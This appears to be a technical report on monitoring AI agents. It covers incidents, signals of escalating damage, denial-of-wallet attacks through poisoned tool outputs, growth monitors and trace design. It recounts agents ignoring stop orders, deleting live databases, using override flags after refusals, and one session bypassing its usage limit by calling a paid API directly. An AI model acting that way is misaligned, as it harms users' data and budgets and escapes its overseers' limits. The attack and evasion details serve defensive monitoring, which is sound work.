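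A monitor that checks one run at a time will probably miss a retry storm, because each agent makes only a few retries that look sensible. The service can track the ratio of total attempts to distinct requests, which stays near one in normal operation and would approach four in the example. An alarm based on this ratio should stay on until the ratio falls, even if somebody has repaired the original fault.

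### Damage that grew over several actions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that the agent's software shortened the context and lost that instruction. Her screenshot includes these messages:

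| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | Asks what is going on |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

Meanwhile, the agent's commands grew broader. One searched for up to 20 messages. Another had a comment about deleting everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, and a later one was meant to loop until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

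The earliest clear sign was the first delete command, since Yue hadn't approved it. To catch it, a monitor would have needed her original instruction, stored outside the shortened context. A monitor without that instruction could still have reacted at 6:01, when the agent kept going after a direct order to stop.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a user's report, since deleted, of trying Google's Gemini CLI in July 2025. The user asked the agent to move the files in a folder into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist. Each move destroyed a file, probably by overwriting the one moved before it. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and concluded that the move had worked.

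A monitor could have detected the problem when the command failed, before the agent lost anything. It could also have detected it after the first move or two by counting the files, because moving files should leave their total number unchanged. The agent's own check couldn't reveal the problem, since the original folder would be empty whether the files had arrived or disappeared.

The third case took about an hour on the evening of 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to set up another website. Fortune (2026) reported the incident, and Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a detailed timeline. The agent was working with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and Grigorev had left that file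 on his old computer.

1. At about 10 PM the agent started the deployment. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating it again.
2. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to identify and delete only the duplicates, and it began removing them through AWS's command-line tool.
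4. He gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent wrote "I cannot do it" and switched to Terraform's destroy command. At about 11 PM the command removed the live database, its network and its servers, along with the automatic backups.

AWS found a surviving copy and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

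The first sign of trouble came in step 2, when the plan for adding one website included building a whole environment, which Grigorev noticed himself. The last good chance to catch the problem came just before step 5. A monitor could have compared the resources the command would remove with those created that evening, and found that the database was set to be removed but had not been created that evening. Grigorev saw the command and let it run because removing Terraform's resources through Terraform seemed logical. Almost all the harm came from that one command, so by a strict reading this was a single-step failure at the end of an escalating series.

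The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* (2026) describes a developer's report, dated 28 July 2026, of a deletion that happened without a series of destructive retries beforehand. A Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing a personal project's database when it ran a command to compare two versions of the database's structure. The command needed a disposable database to work in, but the agent supplied the address of the live one, and the database tool Prisma deleted all 22 tables. A monitor counting deletions would have found none before the command ran, so only a check of the command's arguments could have prevented the loss.

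An undo period can still limit the damage from a single step. Tom's Hardware reports that after an agent deleted PocketOS's database in one call, the company's cloud provider, Railway, made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

### Signals from side effects

These cases suggest five measurements a monitor can take of an agent's effects on outside systems, if the record includes those effects. All five can also rise when the agent is working properly.

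| Signal | Example of failure | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls per verified result | An agent sends a payment five times without confirming one | A bulk migration writes 10,000 rows and checks them at the end |
| Writes after a permanent error | An agent resubmits a record that the database has rejected as invalid | The agent has corrected the record |
| Number and variety of objects touched | A clean-up of duplicate servers reaches a live database | A planned clean-up covers several systems |
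| Widening arguments | A deletion grows from 20 emails to every old email | A staged change goes from ten records to all of them |
| Falling row or file counts | Files leave one folder and don't arrive in another | A scheduled job removes expired records |

A result is verified once someone has confirmed the intended effect in the outside system. The number of writes since the last confirmation measures how far an agent has gone without checking. To catch duplicates, a monitor can also look for several effects with the same purpose, such as two charges for one invoice. It needs the invoice number to tell a duplicate charge from a second, identical order that the customer meant to place.

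After a permanent error, the next thing to check is whether the agent has changed its request. An unchanged request will fail again. A changed one may be a proper repair, or it may only remove a safeguard. Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that error messages often mention the option that overrides them, such as a "force" flag, and that agents tend to use it. In one case Madden mentions, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. A new override flag right after a refusal is therefore a strong warning sign, although it can be harmless on a test database that the agent is allowed to erase.

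To check whether a deletion's arguments have widened, a monitor can run the search part first and count the matches. Comparing the text of the arguments isn't enough, because "older than 15 February" and "older than 15 January" differ by one word but may match very different numbers of emails. The monitor should also sort objects by origin, since deleting fifty temporary files that the agent created during the run may matter less than deleting one database that existed before the run.

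Counting deleted files would have helped in a September 2026 case. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer reported that Claude Code was clearing out a test environment containing 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files. It followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. An alarm set at 7,300 deletions would have gone off with 87% of the deletions still to come, but only about 15 seconds into the process, assuming a steady pace. A person would hardly have had time to react, so the alarm would have had to stop the process automatically. If the agent had started all the deletions with one command, a monitor that acts only between tool calls would also have acted too late.

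The innocent causes in the table are mostly planned, so somebody can state their scope beforehand. A migration might cover 10,000 rows in two tables, and a clean-up might cover 7,300 files in one folder. A monitor can then ignore a high count within that scope and react quickly to anything outside it. This works only if the scope names specific objects. A plan to "remove the duplicate resources" would still have described Grigorev's clean-up correctly when the agent was about to delete his database.

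## Cost spikes from poisoned inputs

An agent can run up a large bill without damaging any outside system. The spike often begins with a poisoned input, whether planted by an attacker or produced by accident, like the null value that led the ledger agent to spend about $50,000. Poisoned data can come from anything the agent reads. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against runaway spending, lists tool results, documents, database records and error messages among the possible sources.

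Security reports often use "poisoned" more narrowly. Mandiant warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a way to scout a company's network. Attackers often do this by prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, usually to make it steal data or switch to a different task. A cost attack can use the same technique, but the agent keeps its original task and may well complete it, so a monitor that looks only for stolen data or wrong answers will miss the attack.

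Security researchers call deliberate attacks of this kind denial of wallet. The term comes from serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each use. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett defined it in 2021 as forced financial exhaustion, in which the attacker triggers work cheaply and the victim pays for it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In this version, the attacker only has to control the output of one approved tool. That output stays in the agent's context, so the victim pays for it again at every later step.

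### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Suppose a run starts with a prompt of *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* tokens, and everything stays in the context. The first call to the model processes *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and call number *n* processes *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. Over *N* calls, the total input is

*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the second grows roughly with the square of that number because the model rereads all earlier results at every call. The formula omits the model's own replies, which are also added to the context, so real totals are somewhat higher.

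With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, and an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the totals are:

| Calls | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | $0.20 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 | $0.69 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 | $3.98 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 | $15.45 |

Ten times as many calls cost 79 times as much. The second half of the 100-call run uses 74% of its tokens, so an alarm that stopped the run at call 50 would still save most of the money.

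A poisoned input can also raise the cost of a run without adding steps. In a run of *N* calls, the model processes the result of call *k* in each of the *N* − *k* later calls. If call 2 of a 20-call run returns an extra 50,000 tokens, the model processes them 18 times. That adds 900,000 tokens to the 230,000 the run would otherwise have used.

Zhang and colleagues observed this rereading in eight runs of a short document search with GPT-5.5. In one run, they added 400 tokens of filler to the first result only, and each of the three later calls grew by 404 to 407 tokens. In another, they added filler to every result, and the later calls grew by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens. When the surrounding program removed the filler before the next call, the extra input disappeared. The agent found the right document in all eight runs.

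The cost per call eventually levels off because every model has a maximum context, and many programs shorten the history before they reach it. By then, each call is close to its maximum cost.

### What caching changes

Caching makes the rereading cheaper. In the worked example, each call stores only the newest result and reads the rest from the cache at a tenth of the base price. At the Anthropic prices given earlier, the 10-call run costs as much as 19,150 uncached tokens, and the 100-call run as much as 631,150.

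Caching cuts the bill for the long run by 88%, but the long run still costs 33 times as much as the short one. Part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of calls, though that part is a tenth of its former size. Cached text also takes up as much of the context as any other text. If a slow tool leaves the cache unused for longer than its storage period, the discount lapses and the program has to pay to store the whole context again.

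Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, gave OpenClaw, the agent Summer Yue had used on her inbox, a malicious add-on that made it go through needless steps before it received the data it requested. They counted cached and fresh input separately. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 91% of the input came from the cache in both ordinary and attacked runs. A cache discount therefore lowers both bills, but the attacked run still costs 16.4 times as much as the ordinary one.

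With Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the additional input was cached text, so caching offset more of the attack's cost. Total input rose 5.1-fold, but its cost rose only about 3.1-fold if a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one.

### What the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues took their main measurements from 243 runs on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. In the attack runs, the researchers controlled what an approved tool returned. Their six kinds of attack enlarged the input, prompted long replies or kept the run going. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may react differently.

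The study's amplification factor divides a run's total input by the input of its first call:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *p*₁

where *p*ᵢ is the number of input tokens in call *i*. The highest factor was 14,293, in a run of Mistral Large.

Healthy runs also reread their history, and their median factors were between 24 and 55 in five of the six families, so this number is not a comparison with a healthy run. The factor also depends heavily on the length of the first prompt. The 10-call run in the worked example has a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and a factor of 32.5. With a first prompt of 200 tokens, it would process fewer tokens in total (47,000) but have a factor of 235.

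A fixed threshold on the factor would make a poor alarm. One healthy GPT-4o run scored 208.7, higher than any of the ten runs in which the researchers used their simplest attack on GPT-4o-mini.

The dollar figures are easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had prices for 69 attack runs and nine healthy ones:

| | Median cost | Highest cost | Runs above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |
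| Attack runs | $0.715 | $3.404 | 51 of 69 |

The median attack run cost about 50 times as much as the median healthy run. This ratio is only a rough guide to the effect of the attacks, because there were few healthy runs and they involved a different task. Each attack run also cost little, so an attacker would need to affect many runs, or much longer ones, to do serious financial harm. At the median prices, a service that handles 10,000 runs a day would pay $7,150 a day instead of $140 if every run were attacked.

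Results varied widely even when the researchers repeated the same attack on the same model. In one set of eleven runs on Llama 3.3 70B, at least six had a factor of 1.0, which means the model made no second call, but another reached 2,437. A company that tried this attack only once on its own agent could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

### Long runs and large results

The number of turns explains much of the difference between models. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the average amplification factor rose with the average number of turns (rank correlation 0.79). When Zhang and colleagues recalculated 44 attack runs as if each had stopped after two, three or four turns, the gap between the families with high and low amplification shrank from about 4-fold to 1.5-fold.

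Another test held run length constant at four turns. Healthy runs and runs under three kinds of attack all completed the same tasks, with five runs per condition on each of two providers. The attacked runs cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the healthy ones. One kind of attack cost less than the healthy runs on one provider, probably because it keeps its early results small. The very large cost multiples therefore seem to come mainly from getting the agent to continue, with larger results making each additional turn more expensive.

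The researchers measured the cost of stored history by running 12 tasks under three policies: keeping every earlier tool result in full, deleting earlier results, and replacing them with short summaries written by fixed rules. Keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other two policies, even with cache discounts included. Each task had only three tool steps, and the formula implies a larger extra cost in longer runs.

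However, deleting the history is a poor remedy. In a second version of the same 12 tasks, the agent needed its earlier results. It succeeded in only two tasks on each provider after deletion, compared with 10 on one provider and 11 on the other with summaries. Summaries look like the better choice, but in the CodeGym experiments they could also make agents loop more, and these three-step tasks are too short to show that effect.

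### Why the published multiples are so different

Other researchers have reported multiples from under 3 to several hundred. Much of the spread comes from what they counted and what they compared it with. In the worked example, suppose a healthy run makes 10 calls, an attacked run makes 100, and the model writes 100 tokens at each call. All of these figures then describe the same attack:

- Output rises 10 times.
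- The cost of input rises 33 times with caching.
- Total input rises 79 times.
- Total input is 2,575 times the input of the attacked run's first call.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious tool can multiply the cost of a query by up to 658, counting only output tokens. That figure comes from Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 without it. The experiments used a simulator and tasks that called for a single tool, so an agent that wasn't under attack had very little to write.

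The output of 57,255 tokens was the smallest among the twelve combinations of model and task set on which the researchers tried their full attack. ByteDance's Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens on one set of tasks, but that was only 65.5 times the average of 1,298 in its healthy runs.

*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents with and without 14 malicious tools among the tools available to them. With the malicious tools, a coding agent running MiniMax-M2 used 142.4 times as many input and output tokens in total, averaged over seven problems. With DeepSeek-V3.2 the multiple was 5.5, and a simpler kind of agent reached at most 14.59.

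Some of the coding runs never stopped on their own and exhausted their budgets without producing an answer. Their multiples depend partly on the size of those budgets. The experiment allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, and a lower limit would have produced lower multiples.

Dong and colleagues found the smallest multiples, from 2.74 to 16.40 for total input. They used a complete OpenClaw installation, in which even an ordinary request carries long instructions and tool descriptions. Healthy runs already processed between 13,337 and 60,593 input tokens, so the same number of extra tokens produced a smaller multiple. An earlier version of *Clawdrain* reported a multiple of 6 to 7, which Zhang and colleagues quote.

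| Study | Tokens counted | Compared with | Highest multiple | Tokens used in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input | First call of the same run | 14,293 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output | Same tasks with the original tool | 658 | 57,255 |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output | Same problems without the malicious tools | 142.4 | 6.5 million |
| Dong and colleagues | Input | Ordinary request to the same agent | 16.4 | 218,697 |

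Even within one study, a larger multiple doesn't guarantee a larger bill. In *Clawdrain*, the strongest attack multiplied the cost of a Gemini request by 14.8, from $0.02 to $0.29. It multiplied the cost of a Claude request by only 5.4, but that request started at $0.19 and rose to $1.01.

*SkillBloat* (2026), which tests malicious add-on instructions for coding agents, reports token use as high as 75.86 times normal on a single task. It also reports that the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The extra dollars per run are more useful for setting a budget than the multiple.

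### When the answer is still right

A correct answer is weak evidence that nothing went wrong during a run. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B completed 98.1% of one set of tasks without an attack and 96.2% under attack. Other models' completion rates fell further, with Qwen-3-32B dropping from 94.6% to 80.5%, but most attacked runs still completed the user's task.

How much an attack lowers accuracy depends on the type of task. On a test of difficult science questions, Lee and colleagues found that most models kept nearly all their accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On a set of programming problems, three models solved fewer than 10% once the malicious tools were present. A falling success rate can therefore reveal an attack on programming work, where the agent has to check its answer repeatedly, but it may not reveal one on simple question answering.

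Monitors that read the text also did badly. Zhou and colleagues gave complete traces to two safety models that check conversations for harmful material. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, which isn't surprising because the traces contained no harmful material. A filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability also failed, because the malicious tool's messages scored well within the range of ordinary tool documentation.

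How the agent displays its work determines what a user can notice. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may replace the calls with brief progress messages. A scheduled job may show nothing while it runs. In all three cases, the logs and usage records still contain the extra calls. In one attacked Gemini run, the agent made nine more model calls than normal and took 56 seconds longer.

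These attacks can also harm people who don't pay for the tokens. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload on the same hardware as the attacked agents, its speed fell by about half.

### A monitor that watches growth

Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that needs only the size of each prompt. Let *p*ₜ be the number of input tokens in call *t*, and let Δ*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ be the increase since the previous call. The monitor raises an alarm if

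Δ*p*ₜ > *A*, or if both Δ*p*ₜ / *p*₁ > *R* and Δ*p*ₜ > *M*

The first condition catches any increase of more than *A* tokens. The second catches an increase that is large compared with the run's first prompt. The minimum *M* keeps the monitor from flagging trivial increases in runs that began with a very short prompt. The middle of the study's three settings uses *A* = 10,000 tokens, *R* = 3 and *M* = 2,000.

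For example, suppose a tool returns 7,000 tokens. If the run began with a 2,000-token prompt, the increase is 3.5 times the first prompt, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the run began with a 20,000-token prompt, the increase is 0.35 times the first prompt, and the monitor does not.

In live use, the program can run this check after a tool returns a result but before sending that result to the model. An alarm at that point can prevent the cost of the model's first reading as well as all the later ones. The check takes a few microseconds and doesn't need a model.

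The researchers combined the growth monitor with limits on prompt size, tool calls and spending, then replayed 41 recorded attacks against the combination. The growth monitor triggered first in 40 of them. The limits alone stopped four of the six kinds of attack at turns 4 to 6 instead of turn 2. In live tests, the combination stopped 23 of 25 attack runs before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

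The monitor raised two false alarms in 1,050 healthy runs, a rate of 0.19%. Both came from runs with very short first prompts, which make any increase look large. A variant that sets a minimum length and counts any shorter first prompt as that length removed both false alarms but let slightly more of each attack through.

This rate may not hold for longer or messier work. The healthy runs had at most eight turns, and their tools returned simulated results. A coding agent often has good reason to add more than 10,000 tokens in one step. The 17,155-line program file that Edwards-Alexander later split up would almost certainly have set off an alarm if the agent had read it all at once.

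A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens did nearly as well on the same data. It blocked the attacks and raised no false alarms, but it acted later:

| | Average turn at which it acted | Share of the attack's consumption let through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth monitor (variant) | 2.33 | 5.1% | 0 of 1,050 |
| Fixed 20,000-token ceiling | 4.67 | 26.1% | 0 of 1,050 |

If those shares applied to the median attack run, which cost $0.715, the growth monitor would save about 15 cents more than the ceiling. An operator with a few small runs could reasonably choose the simpler ceiling. However, in the same study, fixed caps on steps and spending also interrupted some long legitimate jobs. The growth monitor can miss growth that is slow enough at each step to stay under its thresholds.

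Both rules belong in the program that runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 public projects built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 17 had any of the safeguards they looked for, and only one limited cost.

When the researchers reported the risk, the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit replied that the host application should limit what goes back into the context. That seems right, because a tool doesn't normally have access to the size of the whole prompt and can't control whether the model is called again.

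### Attack or accident

Token counts can't show whether somebody meant to cause a cost spike. A tool result padded by an attacker adds as many tokens to every later prompt as an equally long one produced by mistake. Ordinary requests can also start work that never ends, as Shapira and colleagues found when an agent set up background scripts with no stopping condition.

Lee and colleagues note that models sometimes enter long loops on very hard programming problems even without an attack. To exclude these loops, they used only problems that every model could solve in a normal installation. This made the attack's effect easier to measure, but it also removed the accidental loops that a detector would have to tell apart from malicious ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the two can be told apart.

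Reading a tool's answers may not reveal an attack either, because the answers can be true. *OverServe* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent used a status tool that accurately reported on a background process, which kept changing independently of the agent's calls. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to the status tool, for an amplification of 8.4 times. A test for exact loops would probably find few repeats, because the status kept changing.

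Instructions addressed to the agent in a tool result can suggest an attack, as can an approved tool suddenly returning much longer results to all its users. Neither sign is proof, because legitimate services also return instructions to request the next page, and Dong and colleagues point out that many require several verification steps before they release data. An investigator can look into the tool's history and owner, but a monitor has to decide before the agent's next call.

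For that decision, the monitor doesn't need to identify the cause. The system that Chen, Lyu and colleagues propose first responds to a suspicious pattern, an exhausted budget or a temporary fault in the same way, by freezing the run and working out which charges and outside effects are still unresolved. It may then allow a limited recovery, using a separate pool of tokens that never refills. If the pool did refill, an attacker could get more tokens by causing repeated interruptions. A run interrupted by an ordinary fault can use the same pool, so the system doesn't have to judge intent.

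Stopping the whole run can still give an attacker part of what they want. Zhang and colleagues explain that a poisoned result can use up a run's budget and leave the task unfinished, while costs keep rising if the run has no budget. Removing the suspect material and letting the agent continue avoids both outcomes when it works. In the document-search test, the agent completed the task in both runs where the program removed the filler. That was an easy case because the program knew exactly which text was filler.

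The cause matters more once the spending has stopped. After someone repairs a corrupted record, the next run will probably be normal. If a tool is hostile, its users need to disconnect it and warn others, and the attacker may come back with a different method. The 41 attacks in the replay test were recordings and could not adapt to the monitor, so the results are better evidence about accidents and crude attacks than about an attacker who has studied the thresholds.

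## What the record of a run must contain

Every detector described so far can use only what the record of a run contains. The exact test for loops needs the arguments and result of each call, the growth monitor needs the size of each prompt, and a check for duplicate payments needs the payment system's own data. For any step, the record should show what the agent tried, with which arguments, what came back, what changed outside the agent, what the step cost, and which run or parent agent caused it. A post by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, adds a useful check on whether the agent did what it said it did.

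### Spans and parents

Tracing software usually stores a run as a set of spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, a status and any number of labelled fields. It has its own ID, the ID of the trace it belongs to and, unless it is the top span, the ID of the span that caused it. Following the parent IDs turns the list into a tree:

```
run: enter an invoice
├─ model call
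├─ tool call: create_invoice
│   └─ database write
└─ child agent: check the tax number
    ├─ model call
    └─ tool call: look up number
```

The tree lets a company attribute the cost of work to whatever started it. If *c*(*s*) is the cost of span *s* by itself, its full cost *C*(*s*) is *c*(*s*) plus the full costs of its children. The full cost of the top span is the cost of the run, and the full cost of a child agent's span is that agent's share. If a program fails to pass the IDs on to the next one, the tree loses the branch that would have started there, and the run's total leaves out that branch's cost.

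### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for telemetry. Its semantic conventions define the name and meaning of each field, so a monitor written for one agent can read another agent's trace.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and version 1.42.0 of the core conventions marks the old definitions as moved (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). As of 21 August, the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release, so a company that adopts the conventions has to note which draft its software follows.

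Mixing versions of OpenTelemetry's AI conventions can cause errors that go unnoticed. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and every later release up to 1.41 also changed the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says older software should keep its old field names until a user opts in to the new ones. Two agents in one company can therefore use different names for the same field, and a dashboard that searches for only one name will leave out the other agent.

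OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the available fields, which cover some of the questions better than others:

| Question | What to record | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent try? | Tool, call ID, attempt number | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`; none for attempts |
| With which arguments? | The arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| What came back? | Result or error | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `error.type` |
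| What changed outside? | Objects created, changed or deleted | None |
| What did it cost? | Model, tokens of each kind, price | `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage` fields; none for price |
| Which run or parent caused it? | Trace and parent IDs, agent, conversation | The span's trace ID and parent span ID, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |

A trace can follow the conventions and still contain very little. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and, if the call failed, an error type. The tool's name is recommended, while its arguments and result are opt-in, so the software omits them unless someone turns them on. Even then, the result field applies only to successful calls, and a failed call may leave only a short label such as "timeout".

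The list also has no field for progress. The nearest fields hold an evaluation's score, label and explanation, but Wang points out that OpenTelemetry only stores the score and something else has to produce it. If the company also traces its database, the database spans beneath a tool call can supply some of the missing information about outside effects. A team can add its own fields for everything else, but a monitor from another supplier won't recognise them.

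The input token count already includes cached tokens, and the output count includes reasoning tokens, so adding these fields together counts some tokens twice. Suppose a call has 100,000 input tokens, of which 90,000 came from the cache. If fresh tokens cost $3 per million and cached tokens cost $0.30 per million, the input costs $0.03 + $0.027 = $0.057. A program that charges all 100,000 at the full price and then adds the cached tokens gets $0.327, almost six times the correct cost. Both agent spans and model spans can carry token counts, so adding up every span may also count the same calls twice.

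Someone has to write code to emit each of these fields. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that writing this code for each new framework takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### One run, recorded twice

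In this invented run, an agent has to create an invoice for order 118, but one digit of the customer's tax number is corrupted. The invoicing tool saves a draft before it checks the number. It reports a rejection inside a normal reply, so the status is still "OK". A record with only status codes and latency looks like this:

| Step | Tool | Status | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_order | OK | 0.2 s |
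| 2 | create_invoice | OK | 0.4 s |
| 3 | create_invoice | OK | 0.4 s |
| 4 | read_tax_rules | OK | 0.3 s |
| 5 | create_invoice | OK | 0.5 s |
| 6 | create_invoice | OK | 0.4 s |
| 7 | create_invoice | OK | 0.4 s |
| 8 | create_invoice | Error | 0.1 s |

A fuller record of the same steps looks like this:

| Step | Main argument | Result | Attempt | Drafts for order 118 | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
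| 1 | order 118 | tax number DE12?456789 | – | 0 | $0.02 |
| 2 | DE12?456789 | draft saved, number rejected | 1 | 1 | $0.04 |
| 3 | DE12456789 | draft saved, number rejected | 2 | 2 | $0.07 |
| 4 | Germany | nine digits after "DE" | – | 2 | $0.10 |
| 5 | DE120456789 | draft saved, number rejected | 3 | 3 | $0.14 |
| 6 | DE121456789 | draft saved, number rejected | 4 | 4 | $0.18 |
| 7 | DE122456789 | draft saved, number rejected | 5 | 5 | $0.23 |
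| 8 | DE123456789 | refused, draft limit reached | 6 | 5 | $0.28 |

In the short record, the failure becomes visible only at step 8, because the earlier calls to create_invoice could have produced five correct invoices for five orders. In the fuller record, it becomes visible at step 3, when a second rejected attempt leaves a second draft for the same order. Stopping there would have left two drafts to clean up instead of five and cost $0.07 instead of $0.28. The later steps are worse than either table suggests, because the agent has begun to guess a customer's tax number and might eventually enter a valid one that belongs to somebody else.

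The running cost adds little here because it rises smoothly and stays small. The attempt number is more useful but harder to produce. Each request has a different tax number, so a counter of identical requests would stay at one. The surrounding program has to count attempts for each order instead, so somebody must specify which argument identifies the order.

### Sampling drops the early steps

Storing every span is expensive, so many companies keep only a sample. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace or span when it begins, so it can't take later failures into account. If it keeps 10% of runs, it keeps about 10% of the failing ones. If it instead chooses each span separately at that rate, the chance of keeping both step 2 and step 3 is 1%. For a tool call, the only field that OpenTelemetry lists as important for the decision is the type of operation, which is the same for a harmless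 search and a deletion.

Tail sampling waits, then keeps traces that meet some test, such as containing an error or a long delay. Nothing in the invented run would pass that test before step 8. A sampler that waits for a set time rather than until the run ends may have discarded the steps in which the damage began by the time step 8 occurs. Conference slides by danielgblanco (2025) list the results of inconsistent tail sampling: spans without parents, half-stored traces and, worse, many long traces that are normal.

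The waiting data also takes up memory. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a blog post about the program that gathers and forwards telemetry, warns that the program starts dropping data when memory runs short, so the worst losses come during the worst incidents. Those incidents include retry storms.

It seems better to compute the warning signs before sampling. A monitor that reads each step as it happens can keep a few numbers for every run, such as the count of attempts, the count of new objects and the total cost so far, even if the company later discards most of the text. If a company uploads prompts and replies to separate storage, OpenTelemetry recommends uploading them whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

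### Results left out for privacy or storage

Prompts, replies and tool results are often large and may contain personal data. OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because of storage costs, regulation and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. For production systems with these concerns, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference to it on the span.

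A fingerprint of each call and result takes up much less space than the full text and is enough for the exact loop test. The program should mix a secret key into the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone with the log could recover a short value, such as a tax number, by fingerprinting every possible value and looking for a match. Fingerprints have the same weaknesses as exact matching, but storing a few plain facts with them, such as the error code and the number of rows returned, makes up for some of these.

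CNCF's post recommends removing sensitive material from tool outputs before logging them. Careless redaction can make normal work look like a loop. If the filter replaces every customer's name and number with the same word, an agent that correctly creates fifty invoices appears to make the same call fifty times. Replacing each value with its own code, and using that code every time the value appears, avoids this.

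### Child agents billed to no task

Many agents now start other agents, and most of a run's cost can come from those child agents. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, the developer rulestack describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours in November 2026. Twenty-two long-lived child agents used 2.34 billion of the run's tokens, or 66%. A monitor that added up only the parent's model calls would have missed at least that much.

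Counting child agents isn't enough, because their usage differs so much. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the company's coding agent Codex compared two machines. On one, 360 child agents inherited a long conversation from their parent, while on the other, 352 started in a new session. The first group's usage was 2.6 times the second's.

A child agent can also run on a different model from the one the user expected. Vaughan (2026) found in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* that the Codex tool for starting a child had no setting for the model, so every child ran at the price of the most expensive configuration, even on work that suited a cheaper one. Each child's span should therefore record the parent's ID, the model that answered and the size of the first prompt.

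The link is easiest to lose when an agent starts an ordinary program. Another forum post, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes a session that reached its limit and then wrote a program to call OpenAI's paid API directly, which cost $453 in one day. Codex's request log contained no paid calls because the separate program had made them under its own name. The user found the charges on the billing dashboard.

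A parent can pass its trace ID to such a program through environment variables, settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. This works only if the new program reads the ID and reports its calls, and OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise the method in 2026. Sending all model traffic through a gateway, a server between the agents and the model provider, is more dependable. Wang notes that a gateway can record the model, tokens and latency of every call that passes through it, but not local tool work or calls that bypass it. If only the gateway holds the provider's key, a program written by an agent can't bypass it. Giving each run its own gateway password would then tie every call to a run, including calls from programs that emit no telemetry.

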